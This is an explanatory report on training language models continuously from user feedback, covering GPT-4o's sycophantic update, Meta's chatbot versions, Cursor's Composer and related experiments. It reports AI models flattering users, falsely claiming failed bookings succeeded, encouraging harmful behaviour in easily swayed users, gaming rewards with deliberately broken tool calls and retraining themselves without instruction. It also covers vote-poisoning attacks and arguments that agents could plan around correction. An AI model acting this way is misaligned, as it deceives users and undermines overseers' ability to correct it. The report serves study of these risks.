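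An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, even though the primary signal still has most of the weight. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights or said how much each change contributed.

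The new model praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's tests before release hadn't caught this. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. In the A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

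The A/B test result is less reassuring than it looks, because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-ups, and its A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, users' choices between two responses, and how much people use the product. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will score better on these tests, and a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

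OpenAI's expert testers came closest to finding the problem. Some said the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company chose to trust its favorable numbers over these impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night its staff quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday they began rolling back to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It also said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight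 to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems of personality, reliability or deception block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It planned to try some updates on volunteers first, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Several of these measures depend on people spending time with a model before the public gets it. A system updated every five hours could have gone through 14 more versions in the three days OpenAI took to recognize the problem.

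### Fifteen versions of Meta's character chatbots

Meta has published a longer record of a model that was updated less often. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model, which plays characters created by users on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight by April 2025, about one a month.

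After each release, Meta filtered and sampled the new conversations, taking no more than 3% from any one character. Paid annotators compared pairs of responses, and Meta trained reward models on their choices. It used these reward models to train the next version, which it then compared with the current one in a seven-day A/B test. Meta aimed to raise engagement, which it measured as breadth (how regularly people used the chatbots) and depth (how much active users chatted). Seven of the eight public versions improved on the previous one, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

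Version 12 was the exception. On conversations from users, the reward model scored its responses higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testers, the rate was only 43.7%. With real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Training had led the model to produce kinds of responses that the reward model couldn't score reliably. Meta now treats a very high rate as a warning and tries to keep the rate below 65%.

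Nie and colleagues also give some of the best evidence that fresh data helps a language model. They trained two copies of the same model by reinforcement learning, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, the copy trained on fresh conversations had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. This supports Cursor's case for on-policy data, although both copies wrote their own new responses and only the conversations they responded to differed in age.

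The reward models also became less accurate on newer conversations. One trained on annotators' choices up to late September 2024 matched their choices 72.5% of the time on September's batch of stored conversations, but only 57.2% of the time on October's, where guessing would score 50%. Retraining on the October batch raised the October figure to 72.1%. So a company that updates its chatbot quickly may need new human judgments almost as often as new conversations.

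Meta tried using emoji reactions and other user behavior as rewards, and concluded that these signals were unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups learned to favor flattery. They also gave a thumbs-up to final answers but not to clarifying questions, so the signal favored long answers over questions. Composer's reward, by contrast, led the model to ask too many questions. Meta now uses predictions of user behavior only to help choose examples for the model to imitate.

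A chatbot can also pick up bad habits from conversations with its earlier versions. Meta's researchers removed all emojis from the text that the reward model saw, so that it could no longer favor them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of the earlier messages in each conversation, many of which came from a previous version of itself. To break this feedback loop, Meta also had to clean the conversations.

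### Whether real users make hacking harder

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also "harder for the model to get away with". In a simulation, a model that exploits a flaw gets a higher score, and nothing else reveals the problem. Real users are trying to get work done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack effectively becomes a bug report. The paper adds that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is true, but reward hacking happens when the reward doesn't capture what users want.

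Composer's two hacks give the claim only limited support. Users presumably disliked the broken tool calls, but the system discarded those examples, so users' annoyance couldn't lower the score. Engineers noticed the problem with the clarifying questions by tracking how often the model edited code, which they could also have done in a simulation.

Meta's version 12 fits the claim better. The reward model's score rose while real users became less engaged, and Meta found this out in a live test because it had a control group, a week of data and a measure separate from the reward. But a team that releases a version every five hours can't run a week-long test on each one. It could keep some users on an old version and compare the groups over a longer period, as some recommendation teams do.

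GPT-4o is the clearest counterexample, because users in the A/B test preferred the faulty version. Users did help to expose the fault after the full release, but through public complaints and other feedback that OpenAI's staff had to interpret. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had favored the faulty version.

Cursor's claim is therefore plausible for faults that users notice soon, dislike and react to in a way the company records. Programming has many such faults, because code that doesn't run is hard to ignore. But Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a security hole may go unnoticed for months. As Composer takes on longer jobs, Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer, since users will judge finished work instead of single edits. A user who asks for personal advice may never find out that a reply was bad, and may enjoy it more than a good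 one. The companies' reports cover only the hacks that somebody found, so they can't show how many were missed.

### Later deployments, and general models

Other companies have since started to train on live use, mostly in narrow products. *InitGen* (2026) describes a model that suggests questions when someone opens an AI assistant. Its engineers update it daily from new interactions. Like a recommender, it gets feedback only on what users see, which in this case is the suggestions that pass later filtering and ranking.

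The startup Trajectory, which launched in 2026 with $15 million in funding, wants to make this kind of training available to any company with an AI product, according to MediaPost's *Former Apple, Google Researchers Discover AI's Learning Loop*. Its software records users' corrections, edits and repeated requests. AI Engineer's *Trajectory* adds that customers choose which data to train on, and that each update must pass their tests and approval process before release. A fully automatic loop might leave out that review, though there are no public results yet to show how well the approach works.

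The main general-purpose models still don't learn this way. The closest to an exception is Grok 4.20, which Elon Musk's company xAI released as a public beta in February 2026. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on a retailer's blog, says the model updated its capabilities every week based on real-world use. The news site AIGazine describes a weekly cycle of release, feedback, learning and A/B tests. Neither is a strong source, and xAI does not appear to have published a technical account. The weekly releases could have involved anything from retraining on users' conversations to ordinary bug fixes.

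Later Grok models seem to have used people's activity in larger batches, if at all. Cursor says it trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now called, on data that included trillions of tokens of interactions between programmers, code and AI agents. This is learning from use, but in one training run before release. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) attributes that model's gains to model-generated data, engineering data and reinforcement learning on set tasks, and doesn't mention live feedback.

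SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the product was renamed Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Cursor's *Composer* page still features the post on real-time training, but the page doesn't specify whether the current version, Composer 2.5, follows the five-hour schedule. SpaceX now owns both a general-purpose model and the pipeline that trained a coding model on live use, so it could try combining them sooner than most of its rivals.

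## Experiments on language models that learn from user feedback

Researchers can look for faults that companies might miss in live use by planting a weakness in the feedback, training a model on it and checking whether the usual tests detect the result. They mostly use simulated users, partly because letting a model practice manipulation on real people would be unethical.

### Chatbots that learned whom to manipulate

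*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model with ordinary safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, who gave it a thumbs up or down. The researchers then trained it on these ratings using KTO, a method that needs only separate good and bad examples, and used the new version in the next round.

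In one type of conversation, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure, and they tended to give bad ratings if the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another type, users described a temptation such as drug use and gave good ratings for encouragement. At first the chatbot almost always answered such users responsibly, but within a few rounds it began encouraging them.

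Not everyone rewards bad advice, so the researchers repeated the second test with a mixed population in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Background notes in the conversation described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behavior while treating everyone else properly. It also learned this when the notes didn't mention gullibility and the two groups differed in some other way.

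An invented example shows why training favors treating gameable users differently. Suppose they approve of 90% of encouraging replies and 30% of honest ones, while other users approve of 20% and 70%, respectively. If 2% of users are gameable, a chatbot that is honest with everyone gets 69.2% approval, one that encourages everyone gets 21.4%, and one that encourages only the gameable users gets 70.4%. A company that looked only at average approval would see the change from the first chatbot to the third as a small improvement. Unlike the recommender in Krueger and colleagues' simulation, which gained by changing its users, the third chatbot only has to recognize the users who will reward encouragement.

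### Tests and safeguards that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The scores were often no worse than the original model's even when every user in training had been gameable, and they were no different when only 2% had been. The harmful behavior depended on who was asking, and general tests probably contain few users who resemble the targets. OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy before each release might therefore miss this kind of fault.

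A second language model reading conversations like those used in training could recognize the more blatant harm but often missed subtler manipulation. Only the company that trains a chatbot can easily run this check, because outsiders don't have the conversations.

The researchers also tried two safeguards. First, they mixed in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This barely reduced the harm in the conversations about temptation, but it improved the model's scores on the public tests. Second, they had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking test, the chatbot then stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This behavior is harder to recognize as a fault, since a good travel agent might ask the same question.

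Training data other than approval ratings can also make models sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) identified a pattern in models' internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy and measured how strongly different training data matched it. Both the example answers that models learn to imitate and the data on people's preferences leaned toward sycophancy, so a company that stopped using thumbs-up data could still end up with a sycophantic model.

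### What one user's votes can change

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single user could mislead a language model with only prompts and votes, much as spammers tried to mislead Gmail's filter. The user can't write the model's answers, but can get it to produce a false statement some of the time and then vote for it. The researchers mixed these votes with ordinary feedback, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the result, and then questioned it without the attacker's prompts.

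When 200 of 2,000 training examples came from the attacker, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal over a true one 65% of the time, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so the test would not have revealed the attack. As in Souly and colleagues' work on backdoors, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

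The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, as chatbots normally do. Its answers then showed no effect from the invented animal or the false news, even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 of 10,000 examples poisoned, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. The attack did still work for insecure programming. With the original 200 examples, 60% of the model's programs contained the security flaw that the attacker had voted for. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor a habit it already has than to overwrite what it knows. The result is worrying for coding assistants, because their users may not notice such flaws for months.

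The strength of the attack may also depend on the training method. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the paper reports effects of 11% on the two-choice questions and 5% on the open-ended ones. It describes these as comparable to the KTO results, but they look considerably weaker.

The experiments don't include the defenses a large company might have. A limit of ten votes per account, similar to the caps Bursztein recommends, would be only a small obstacle, since an attacker could supply 200 examples with as few as 20 accounts. Checking whether votes come from unusual prompts might work better. Researchers are also developing training methods meant to withstand reversed votes, as in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026).

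### A year of nightly updates

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes repeatedly deploying a model and training it on the resulting experience, and describes this as a "virtuous cycle" in which better models produce better data. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested how long such improvement lasts by running 127 simulated deployments of models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, some for a year. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, which in most runs were purchases from a simulated online shop. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes.

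When the judge knew the true outcomes, the model's score on separate shopping tasks rose from 15 to 64 out of 100 in two weeks and stayed above 55 for the rest of the year. When the model judged its own work with the help of users' comments, its average score peaked at 52 around day six, then fell back to 15 by day 14 and to 5 after a year.

Kongsilp then trained a separate model to judge each attempt from the user's reaction. When the assistant failed, the simulated shoppers often thanked it for trying and then left. One version of the judge wrongly classified such thanks as approval. In three of five runs, the shopping model trained on one to three of these failures on the first night. By the next day its score was 3 or lower, and it never recovered.

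An improved judge first checked whether the user's reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. Four of the five runs that used it scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the scores of runs with a perfect judge. But by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at least 90% of the attempts they learned from were real successes. The improved judge accepted about two attempts a day, while the perfect one accepted about 20. Kongsilp did not establish whether learning from so few attempts caused the decline.

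A judge can't reliably tell from users' reactions whether an agent succeeded if the users don't know what happened. In a customer-service test, customers couldn't see the database, so they sincerely thanked the agent for changes it had never made. About 80% of the conversations the judge accepted were failures, and the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Training only on true successes also lowered the rate, to 13%. Most of those successes involved airline bookings, and the model got worse at phone support, which it never practiced. Real feedback can mislead in similar ways. At Meta, Nie and colleagues found that models trained to predict users' reactions relied too heavily on the mood of earlier messages instead of judging the latest reply.

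The shopping results may exaggerate how easily a model can lose a skill. The model learned little in the shop except how to finish a purchase, which it had done in only 19% of test tasks before training. A score near zero meant it had stopped buying. The runs without a perfect judge also gave the model second attempts and trained it on comparisons between good and bad attempts, so the judge may not explain the whole difference.

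### Whether harmless updates weaken refusals

Before release, developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and later updates could accidentally undo this training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which fewer than 100 training steps on ordinary instructions, with no harmful content, sharply reduced refusals in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The damage varies between models. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained several models on 400 harmless conversations and then tested them on 40 harmful requests. Four models that had recently received a new kind of safety training lost its effects. One model's score for harmful answers, where lower is safer, rose from 0.09 to 0.83. Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its developer's original safety training, stayed at 0.12. The original training may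 have been more thorough, but this one comparison can't establish that.

The choice of training examples also matters. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that the examples that produced the largest changes to a model's weights did the most damage to refusals and truthfulness. Leaving them out preserved much more of the earlier training, and the model still learned its new tasks fairly well. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites work in which harmless examples weakened safety when they resembled harmful ones in the model's internal processing, so screening for harmful content would not be enough.

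Other trained behaviors besides refusals are also at risk. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that long training on harmless instructions weakens resistance to sycophancy. It also warns that a model can do well on questions like those in its safety training while its other behavior gets worse. Updates may also happen without a developer's decision. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) describes coding agents that retrained and replaced their own underlying model during routine maintenance without being told to.

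### Learning from what users say next

Most of these tests of refusals used standard training sets, not users' reactions. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, instead trained models on 14,000 real conversations. Their method uses no ratings. It compares how likely the model was to write each token of a reply before and after seeing the user's next message:

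A = log π(token | conversation, next message) − log π(token | conversation)

Here π is the probability the model assigns to the token, given the earlier part of the reply. Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence, and complains. If the model originally gave the first unnecessary word a 50% chance, but gives it only 5% when the complaint is added to its input, A is about −2.3, and training makes that word less likely in similar situations. If the user's next message is about something else, A is usually close to zero and the model barely changes.

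After this training, Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher on all five main benchmarks, which covered following instructions, creative writing, mathematics, coding and knowledge. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on one test of answer quality but got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the replies in the same conversations, its score on the answer-quality test fell to 18.9. Those replies came from other models, and users had often been dissatisfied with the replies.

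Training on real conversations therefore doesn't inevitably damage a model's general abilities. But none of the five benchmarks measures refusals, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't tell honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model toward unsafe behavior.

A model can overgeneralize even from honest feedback. If one user asks for an explanation with a cooking analogy, the model shouldn't start giving everyone cooking analogies. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to divide each message into corrections that any good answer would need, preferences that suit only some situations, and remarks that contain nothing useful about the task. One added set of weights learns the corrections as default behavior, another learns when a preference applies, and the system ignores the remaining remarks. This limits accidental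 overgeneralization, but an attacker could still present a false claim as a correction.

### Real users, larger models and more rounds

Williams and colleagues chose the 2% in their experiment as a setting, not as an estimate of how many real people would reward harmful advice. Simulated users also don't grow more dependent on a chatbot over months, or learn to steer it as some music listeners do. The researchers cite one study with real people, in which training on human approval led models to mislead paid evaluators about whether answers were correct. That study makes the basic problem more believable, but its models had no information about individual evaluators, so they couldn't target the gullible ones.

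Harmful behavior also increased when Williams and colleagues repeated their training on Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the effect isn't limited to one small model. Results could be better or worse with frontier models, which may judge their own work better than Kongsilp's models did but may also be better at inferring which users are easy to please.

Slow effects are the least tested. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show whether a model would learn to manipulate people gradually. Kongsilp's longest runs had at most 365 updates, while a model on Composer's five-hour cycle could have about 1,750 in a year. A company that already trains on live feedback could test part of this without risk to its customers. It could update a private copy of its model for several months, including feedback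 from a few simulated gullible users, and check whether its release tests detect any manipulation the copy learns.

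## Arguments over how far the precedent carries over to frontier models

People who know this evidence disagree about what it means for general-purpose models. Some think learning from live use is an engineering practice that will spread to these models. Others see the evidence mainly as a warning about proxies and manipulation, or doubt that we can learn much either way from such different systems. Several of these people run or work for companies that would profit if their views proved right.

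### Learning from use as engineering

Cursor's engineers already treat live training as part of running a product. Jackson and colleagues plan to adapt their training loop to longer tasks and tailor Composer to particular organizations. Engineers at Shopify want to feed corrections and rejected outputs back into the company's AI products. Neither group claims to have a method for general-purpose models.

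In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) do expect general agents to learn this way. They argue that data from agents' own experience will eventually dwarf the human-written data that models train on today. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure an action's effects, because an agent trained on expert opinion can't discover methods that the experts underrate. For example, an AI language tutor's reward could come from the student's exam results instead of an expert's opinion of the lesson.

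The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has changed his mind about how soon AI will learn continuously. In June 2025 he wrote on his podcast's site that there was "no obvious way" to fit continuous learning into language models. A year later, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he sketched how it might work by the end of 2027. An AI would work with someone for a week and get a thumbs up or down. If the week went well, the developer would train the base model to make the same predictions as the copy that remembered the week. Kleine Buening and colleagues did something similar with a single message from a user.

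Staff at Anthropic have also been optimistic, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Chief executive Dario Amodei said continual learning may be "not as difficult as it seems", and researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The year is nearly over and the main commercial models still have fixed weights between releases, though a company could have made progress it hasn't made public.

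### The record as a warning

Micah Carroll, who helped lead the experiments in which chatbots learned to target gullible users, thinks companies are putting growth ahead of caution. In The Washington Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025), he says harm could be harder to detect than on social media, where views and likes are public, because only the company would see the few conversations that went wrong. Andrew Ng, founder of DeepLearning.AI, says in the same article that large companies learned a lesson from social media but now offer a "much more powerful" technology.

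People in the recommendation business share part of this concern. American Express's *From Clicks to Trust* (2026) describes engagement as a sensible business goal but also a proxy that can diverge from what users value.

The comparison with social media supports this view less than it may seem to, because most field experiments found that feeds had little effect on people's politics. The GPT-4o episode is better evidence, because the model became worse for its users while scoring well on measures of what they liked.

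### The case for specialists

Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026), by O'Neill and Partridge, argues that the industrial precedent holds for narrow tasks but not for general ones. If a model only summarizes documents, a company can collect examples, retrain the model when they change and test the result, which O'Neill and Partridge call "engineering, not research". They consider a model that works like an employee harder because nobody can list all its tasks in advance, and its manager may give an instruction once and expect it to remember.

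They also argue that learning gets harder as a model becomes more general, because any update to a model that knows many things can disturb something unrelated. So they expect thousands or even millions of specialized models, with another model choosing which to use. Baseten has an interest in this forecast because it sells the infrastructure for running such models, but Composer fits the forecast. In the Sequoia Capital interview about Composer's training, Cursor and its partner Fireworks explain that a model has finite capacity, and that devoting all of it to software engineering makes the model better and cheaper to run.

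Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder at Oak Lab, accepts Tab and Composer as examples of continual learning but doubts that their method will spread far. In the Sequoia Capital interview with Sutton, he points out that each Cursor update combines data from many users. Most uses provide only a single stream of data, and naive training on one example at a time causes catastrophic forgetting. Javed calls this "absolutely an algorithmic gap". Patel makes a similar point about Tab, which learns one narrow objective from all its users. So even some of the people with the strongest expectations that general models will learn from use don't think current methods are enough.

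The strongest version of the specialist view goes too far, though, because a general model has learned from use without obvious damage at least once. Qwen3-8B improved slightly on five varied benchmarks after training on real conversations.

Companies have run continuously updated systems profitably for years, which is reassuring, but their experience also gives reasons to worry about proxies, feedback loops and attackers. A difference between these older systems and a general model can weaken the reassurance while making the worries more relevant.

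### How soon the outcome arrives

An ad model usually receives click feedback within seconds, at almost no cost. Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour. A general model might also help someone win a court case or build a business, but Patel notes that such results can take months or years, and that nobody can rerun the case a thousand times to find out which action made the difference.

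If a model updates every five hours and the result of its advice takes 90 days to appear, that result reflects a version from 432 updates ago. The closest precedent is card fraud detection, where daily retraining on late labels barely helped. The delay therefore makes the precedent less reassuring for much professional work, but not for programming, where tests and users often show quickly whether code runs.

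Silver and Sutton see a benefit in having to wait for real-world results, such as those of a drug trial, because the wait may limit how fast AI improves itself. But this wouldn't slow a model that learned from chat or code.

### Whether one number captures the goal

A model that predicts ad clicks is scored on how well it predicts them, and clicks are easy to record. The score measures the model's predictions, though it is a poor measure of whether an ad was worth showing. No comparable score exists for how well a frontier model answers an arbitrary request.

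Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a single reward doesn't seem to suit a general-purpose AI, and propose training at two levels. At the lower level, the agent learns to maximize a reward that combines measured signals. If a user wants to get fitter, these might be resting heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. At the upper level, the system adjusts how it combines the signals so that users report being more satisfied. If the agent pushed someone to walk so much that they slept badly and complained, the system could give less weight to steps.

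In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that an agent can raise such signals in unwanted ways, such as attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker to get more "steps". Silver and Sutton would reply that the user would complain and the reward would change. This works if users notice the problem and dislike it, but GPT-4o's users gave good ratings to flattery, so the upper level would have made the reward worse.

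The warning drawn from recommender systems applies more strongly to general models, because engagement is an imperfect proxy for whether a video was worth watching, and user approval is probably a worse proxy for whether medical or legal advice was right.

### Where an update takes effect

When ByteDance's Monolith learns about one viewer, much of the change goes into that viewer's own row of numbers. Most of what a recommender learns about one person can't harm its predictions for another. A Composer update adjusts all the weights, so a lesson from one programmer's project can affect the code that everyone else gets. This makes recommenders a considerably less reassuring precedent for frontier models.

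Researchers have several ideas for making updates to language models more local. O'Neill and Partridge describe one called sparse memory fine-tuning, which gives the model a large set of memory slots and changes only those that respond much more to the new material than to ordinary text. This resembles updating a few rows of an embedding table. O'Neill and Partridge doubt it will be enough for a general model, because such models generalize by reusing the same internal features in many contexts.

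Sutton instead wants every weight to have its own step size, most of them tiny, so that a new example changes only a few weights substantially. Google's 2013 ad model used a fixed formula to set a separate learning rate for each feature, whereas Sutton's network would learn its step sizes. Javed thinks this method wouldn't help with existing models, because developers would have to train a new one from scratch to use it.

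A simpler option is to leave the weights unchanged and let the model keep notes about each user. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that notes and better memory will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027. Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* argues that notes can't convey every skill. He writes that if beginners each tried the saxophone once and left notes for the next, none of them would ever play it well.

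Each customer could also have a separate copy of the weights, but this is expensive. Patel estimates that chips run a model such as DeepSeek V3 efficiently only when it is producing more than 2,400 responses at once from the same weights. A person with a private copy might need over 100 times as much computing per response. Large companies could afford a private copy more easily, and smaller customers might manage with a small set of added weights if those could hold what the model needed to learn.

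### The cost of testing a version

Cursor says it can release a version of Composer as often as every five hours, or at most about 1,750 versions a year. At that rate, it would release about 67 later versions during a two-week test, the length of Shopee's live experiment. If Cursor tested one version at a time, it could test 26 a year, or 1.5% of the total. To test every version for two weeks, it would need about 67 test groups running at once. With 1% of users in each group, two-thirds of all users would be in a test.

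Recommendation companies don't run a long live test on every version of a model. An ad company can score each prediction against the next clicks to arrive, which takes little effort and tests nearly everything the model has to do. A test suite for a general model will always miss some tasks, because nobody can list them all. This difficulty weakens the case for updating frontier models as often as recommendation and ad systems, though companies have some ways to reduce the problem.

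Automated tests can run on every version, but small losses are hard to detect. If a model passes 60% of 1,000 tasks, chance alone typically moves its score by about 1.5 points. With a new version every five hours, a loss of 0.05 points per version would be too small to detect between consecutive versions but would add up to about 7 points in a month. Engineers could detect that larger loss by comparing each version with one saved a month earlier. Patel suggests that if governments want to evaluate safety, they should inspect companies monthly or quarterly instead of checking each model before release. At the five-hour pace, a company would release about 146 versions between monthly inspections and 438 between quarterly ones.

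**Staged release** could reveal crashes or broken tool calls within an hour or two, but not hidden security holes or flattery that users enjoy.

**Limits on how far a model may move** are meant to protect what it has already learned. O'Neill and Partridge review evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training a model to imitate new examples, because it mostly strengthens outputs the model already produces. Developers can also penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new model's output probabilities differ from those of a reference model:

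KL = sum over outputs x of p_new(x) × log(p_new(x) / p_ref(x))

If a limit on divergence is always measured from the previous version, many small steps can still take the model a long way. A fixed reference prevents this but also limits how much the model can learn. Even then, the average divergence can stay low when a serious change affects few people. Suppose the probability that a model encourages harmful behavior rises from 1% to 90% for 2% of users. The average divergence over all users is about 0.08. It would also be about 0.08 if the probability of opening with a greeting rose from 50% to 70% for everyone. A limit loose enough to allow the change in greetings would therefore allow the harmful change too.

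A company could also update less often. In December 2025, Patel predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that learning from deployment would have diminishing returns, because the second thousand AI consultants would learn fewer new things than the first thousand. Ad replays also showed diminishing returns as updates became more frequent. With weekly releases, only two later versions would come out during a two-week test. However, Cursor updates quickly partly to keep its training data on-policy, so a slower schedule could make learning less effective.

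Competition may push companies the other way. Patel expects them to release their best models sooner, because a model kept in-house for four months misses four months of learning from customers. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing by April 2025, the month of the sycophantic update.

### The reach of a bad update

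A faulty ad model can misprice billions of ads within hours, so frontier models are not the first systems whose errors can spread widely. But a frontier model's errors can cause more harm that continues after a rollback. Restoring an ad model's old weights stops it from making further mistakes, and most of the damage is lost revenue. Insecure code written by a coding model remains after an older version is restored, and a person may already have acted on a model's bad advice.

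Agents that work for long periods increase this risk because, as Silver and Sutton acknowledge, they give people fewer opportunities to intervene. The precedent supports staged release and fast rollback here, but it is less reassuring because companies have mostly used these methods on systems whose mistakes did little harm.

### Who can influence the data

Patel asks how developers would stop users from planting backdoors or a "malicious inclination" in a shared model, and says he knows of little research on keeping a model safe through constant updates. Spam filtering is the strongest precedent for this problem, because a chatbot trained on public feedback is open to the same kind of attack as a spam filter.

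Spam-filter operators cap each account's influence and compare new models with old ones, and both practices should carry over to frontier models. But attackers of a spam filter mostly want it to accept or block certain messages. Attackers of a general model could target almost any behavior, so defenders would have much more to check.

Private copies would reduce the risk of poisoning, because a user who taught one false things would mainly harm their own results. Javed wants them because he doesn't want to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what a model learns. Patel expects companies to pool what separate copies learn once they know how, which would bring the risk back. He also thinks they may offer discounts to customers who share their data, or withhold the best models from those who refuse. The shared model would then learn from more valuable work, and attackers would have more reason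 to target it.

### Whether the model can act on its own training signal

A click model can affect its future data only through the ads it helps select, but a language model can also ask for a good rating, tell users that a failed task succeeded, or avoid work that might be marked down. Composer made broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data.

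Jackson and colleagues treat each attempted hack as a bug report. Silver and Sutton expect developers to correct a bad reward by trial and error, before the agent does serious harm, though they say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Byrnes calls this approach "the usual agent debugging loop", in which developers train an agent, see what it does, and if they dislike the result, turn it off and change the reward or the training environment. He agrees that it works today and will keep working for a while.

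Byrnes expects correction to fail once agents become good enough at planning. Such an agent would plan around the prospect of correction, as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It might behave well while its developers were watching. Byrnes adds that these agents choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong about unfamiliar plans. Training normally corrects the estimate after the agent has tried the plan, but if the plan was to copy itself elsewhere or edit its own reward, the correction would come too late.

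The argument depends on where a model's behavior comes from. Byrnes thinks today's language models get most of their tendencies from imitating human text, and that this makes their apparent kindness more trustworthy. His prediction is about agents whose behavior comes mainly from reinforcement learning, the kind Silver and Sutton propose. Continual training on rewards could make language models more like those agents, but nobody knows how much training that would take.

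This difference does the most to weaken the reassuring part of the precedent, because no ad model or spam filter could have planned around its engineers. The documented hacks don't show that Composer can, since they were crude and trial and error is enough to explain them. Federico Cassano's remark that Composer sometimes recognizes simulated environments is closer to what Byrnes fears, though a model could learn to behave differently in them simply because simulation and live use reward different things. Cursor could tell these explanations apart by giving Composer identical tasks, varying only whether the context suggests the results will be used for training, and comparing its behavior.
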